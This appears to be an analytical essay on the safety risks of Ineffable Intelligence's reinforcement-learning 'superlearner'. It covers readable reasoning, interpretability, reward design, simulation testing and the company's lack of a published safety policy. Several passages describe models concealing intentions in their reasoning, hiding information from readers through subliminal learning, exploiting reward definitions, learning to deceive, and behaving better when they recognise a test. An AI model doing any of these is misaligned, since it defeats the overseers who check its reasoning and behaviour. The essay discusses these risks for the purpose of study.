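### Can people read its reasoning?

When an LLM works through a problem in English, its developers can check its reasoning. Owain Evans, who has also given Hinton Lectures, says that people can currently detect bad intentions in this reasoning, but that training could make it less useful. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to conceal its intentions. If they reward only the final answer, the reasoning may drift into a strange dialect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed a mild form of this drift, sometimes mixing English and Chinese.

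Some researchers are trying to improve AI performance with "neuralese", reasoning that people cannot read. Evans wants developers to preserve readable reasoning instead. Silver and Sutton expect agents to find better ways to think than human language, and Huang and Lin present the superlearner's "non-human strategies for reasoning" as an attraction. If these ways of reasoning do work better, Ineffable Intelligence will have a strong reason to build a system whose reasoning is hard to check.

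Readable text can also carry information that no reader could notice. In an experiment on what Evans's group calls subliminal learning, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about them. This happened when both models had started from the same network.

Researchers can also study a network's internal activity. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as whether a king was in danger, from the activity of AlphaZero's network, even though it had never seen a human game. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught some of them to four grandmasters. These results suggest that people could understand at least part of what a superlearner knows. But a system with its own language and science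 would be much harder to interpret than AlphaZero, because chess has a small set of well-understood rules and researchers already had names for the concepts in the first study.

### What it would not inherit from people

A developer can tell an LLM in one sentence not to harm anyone. The model may not follow this instruction, but it has learned roughly what the sentence means from human text. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that programmers write RL reward functions in code, not in natural language. The code would have to define harm in terms of measurements, such as heart rates or insurance claims, and the agent could find ways to exploit each definition. An LLM could judge the agent's behaviour instead, but this would bring human data back into training, and the agent might learn to exploit the LLM's mistakes.

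On the other hand, a superlearner would not learn deceit from human text, which contains lies, frauds and stories about rebellious machines. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed told WIRED (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*) that Silver's approach may offer a better way to build aligned AI because it depends less on human behaviour. But human text also contains honesty and concern for others, and a superlearner would not learn those from it either.

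Starting without human text removes one source of deception, but an agent can still learn to deceive if doing so earns rewards. The 2019 poker program Pluribus learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, without examples of human play. Bluffing works whenever an agent can gain from another's false beliefs, so agents that compete in a simulated world would probably learn it too.

### Testing it in simulation

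Silver told WIRED that simulations will let his team see how an agent treats others, including less intelligent agents. The team could watch an agent in far more situations than in the real world, without hurting anyone. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 episodes. If the team ran 1,000 episodes, it would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the behavior. With 100,000 episodes, that chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

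A superlearner might also be easier to test than an LLM at first. LLMs are trained on text about AI safety tests, so they may recognise one and behave better than usual. An agent trained only in a simulated world has no reason to suspect that anyone is watching. This advantage would disappear once the agent learned about people, which it would have to do before it could help with medicine or economics.

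An agent may treat weaker agents well only because they are useful to it. A better test would put it in a situation where it could gain by harming them without being punished. But if the agent keeps learning during such tests, it will learn from the reward to cause harm. The team would have to switch off learning during the tests or reward the agent for being kind, which would require a definition of kindness.

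Even a huge number of tests covers only the kinds of situations the simulation contains. If Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is right, good behaviour towards simulated agents is only limited evidence of how a superlearner would treat people.

Silver has suggested limits on where to use RL. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports on a panel discussion in Heidelberg on 16 September 2025, two months before the company was founded. The physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad described the magnets that steer protons around CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver said RL should be used where mistakes are small and the system can learn from them to avoid big ones, and that he would not recommend "letting an AI loose on nuclear arsenals".

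Training in simulation fits this advice because mistakes there do little harm. But learning from small mistakes is less reassuring if an agent can learn to hide them, as Byrnes fears. Silver also hopes that a superlearner will discover new forms of government and economics, where mistakes could affect millions of people.

### What the company and its investors say about safety

Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told WIRED in April that building a company devoted to superintelligence is "a huge responsibility". Mhatre said that he had pressed Silver on safety and that Silver is very focused on making highly intelligent systems benign.

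The investors' accounts give little detail about safety. The safety section of Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) says the technology's future depends heavily on who builds it and praises Silver for thinking carefully about the consequences, but it mentions no tests, limits or outside oversight. Index Ventures says it "pushed hard on governance" before investing, but does not say what Silver agreed to. Huang and Lin do not discuss safety in their essay. Silver may well be as responsible as his investors believe, but outsiders cannot check this, and a successor might be less responsible.

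The senior staff's job descriptions, as Kahn reports them, don't mention safety either. The six people who joined in September are responsible for RL, science, research engineering, computing infrastructure, "mission acceleration", and fundraising and operations. Some of them, or other employees, may still work on safety.

Searches in December 2026 turned up no published safety policy from Ineffable Intelligence. Such a policy could explain which tests an agent must pass before it gets access to the internet or laboratory equipment, and who has the authority to stop its training.

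The company had released no papers, demonstrations or benchmark results by August 2026, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* FutureSearch expects Silver to prefer one big reveal, like AlphaGo's, to a series of smaller updates. In that case, outside researchers might not be able to look for dangerous behaviour until the system was already highly capable.
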